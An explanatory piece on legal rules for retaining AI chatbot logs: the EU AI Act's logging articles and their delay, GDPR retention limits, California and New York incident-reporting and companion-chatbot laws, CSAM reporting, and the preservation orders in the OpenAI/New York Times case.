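The AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide who gets credit or mark exams. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

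These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Under the EU AI Act, an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because the public uses it, so the imaginary service wouldn't have to keep logs for six months. A recruitment firm that used the same model to rank applicants would have to keep them that long, so it would need its own copies if the model provider deleted its log after 30 days. Article 12 refers to events rather than whole conversations, so the firm might be able to keep scores, decisions and version numbers for six months and delete most of the text sooner.

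Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for storing personal data, may keep only what it needs for a stated purpose, and has to delete the data when that need ends. Preventing abuse can count as a legitimate interest, but the company has to weigh it against users' privacy. Stricter rules apply to information about health, religion or sexuality, all of which come up in conversations with chatbots. The law doesn't set a retention period, so the company has to justify its own. The GDPR still covers a log whose names have been replaced with codes if the company can connect those codes to people.

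American state laws mostly cover incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to store users' conversations, but a developer with no records would struggle to discover or explain an incident.

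Companion chatbots are designed to act as a friend or partner, so users may confide a lot in them. California and New York both require companies that run these chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, California will also require each company to report yearly how often it referred users to crisis services, and the report must not include information that identifies users. A simple counter would be enough for that report, but a low count could mean that few users were in crisis or that the filter missed most of them, and the state couldn't tell which without seeing some of the conversations.

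Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but does not require them to search for it. Because of this duty to report, OpenAI keeps suspected images even for customers with zero-retention contracts.

In the New York Times case, OpenAI's duty to preserve chats conflicted with its duty to delete them. Under the GDPR, a company can cite a legal obligation as its ground for keeping personal data only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law, so an American court order isn't enough by itself. To keep Europeans' deleted chats in 2025, OpenAI therefore needed another ground, such as its interest in defending itself in court. The October order removed that conflict for Europeans, but OpenAI still has to store deleted chats from other users covered by the May order.
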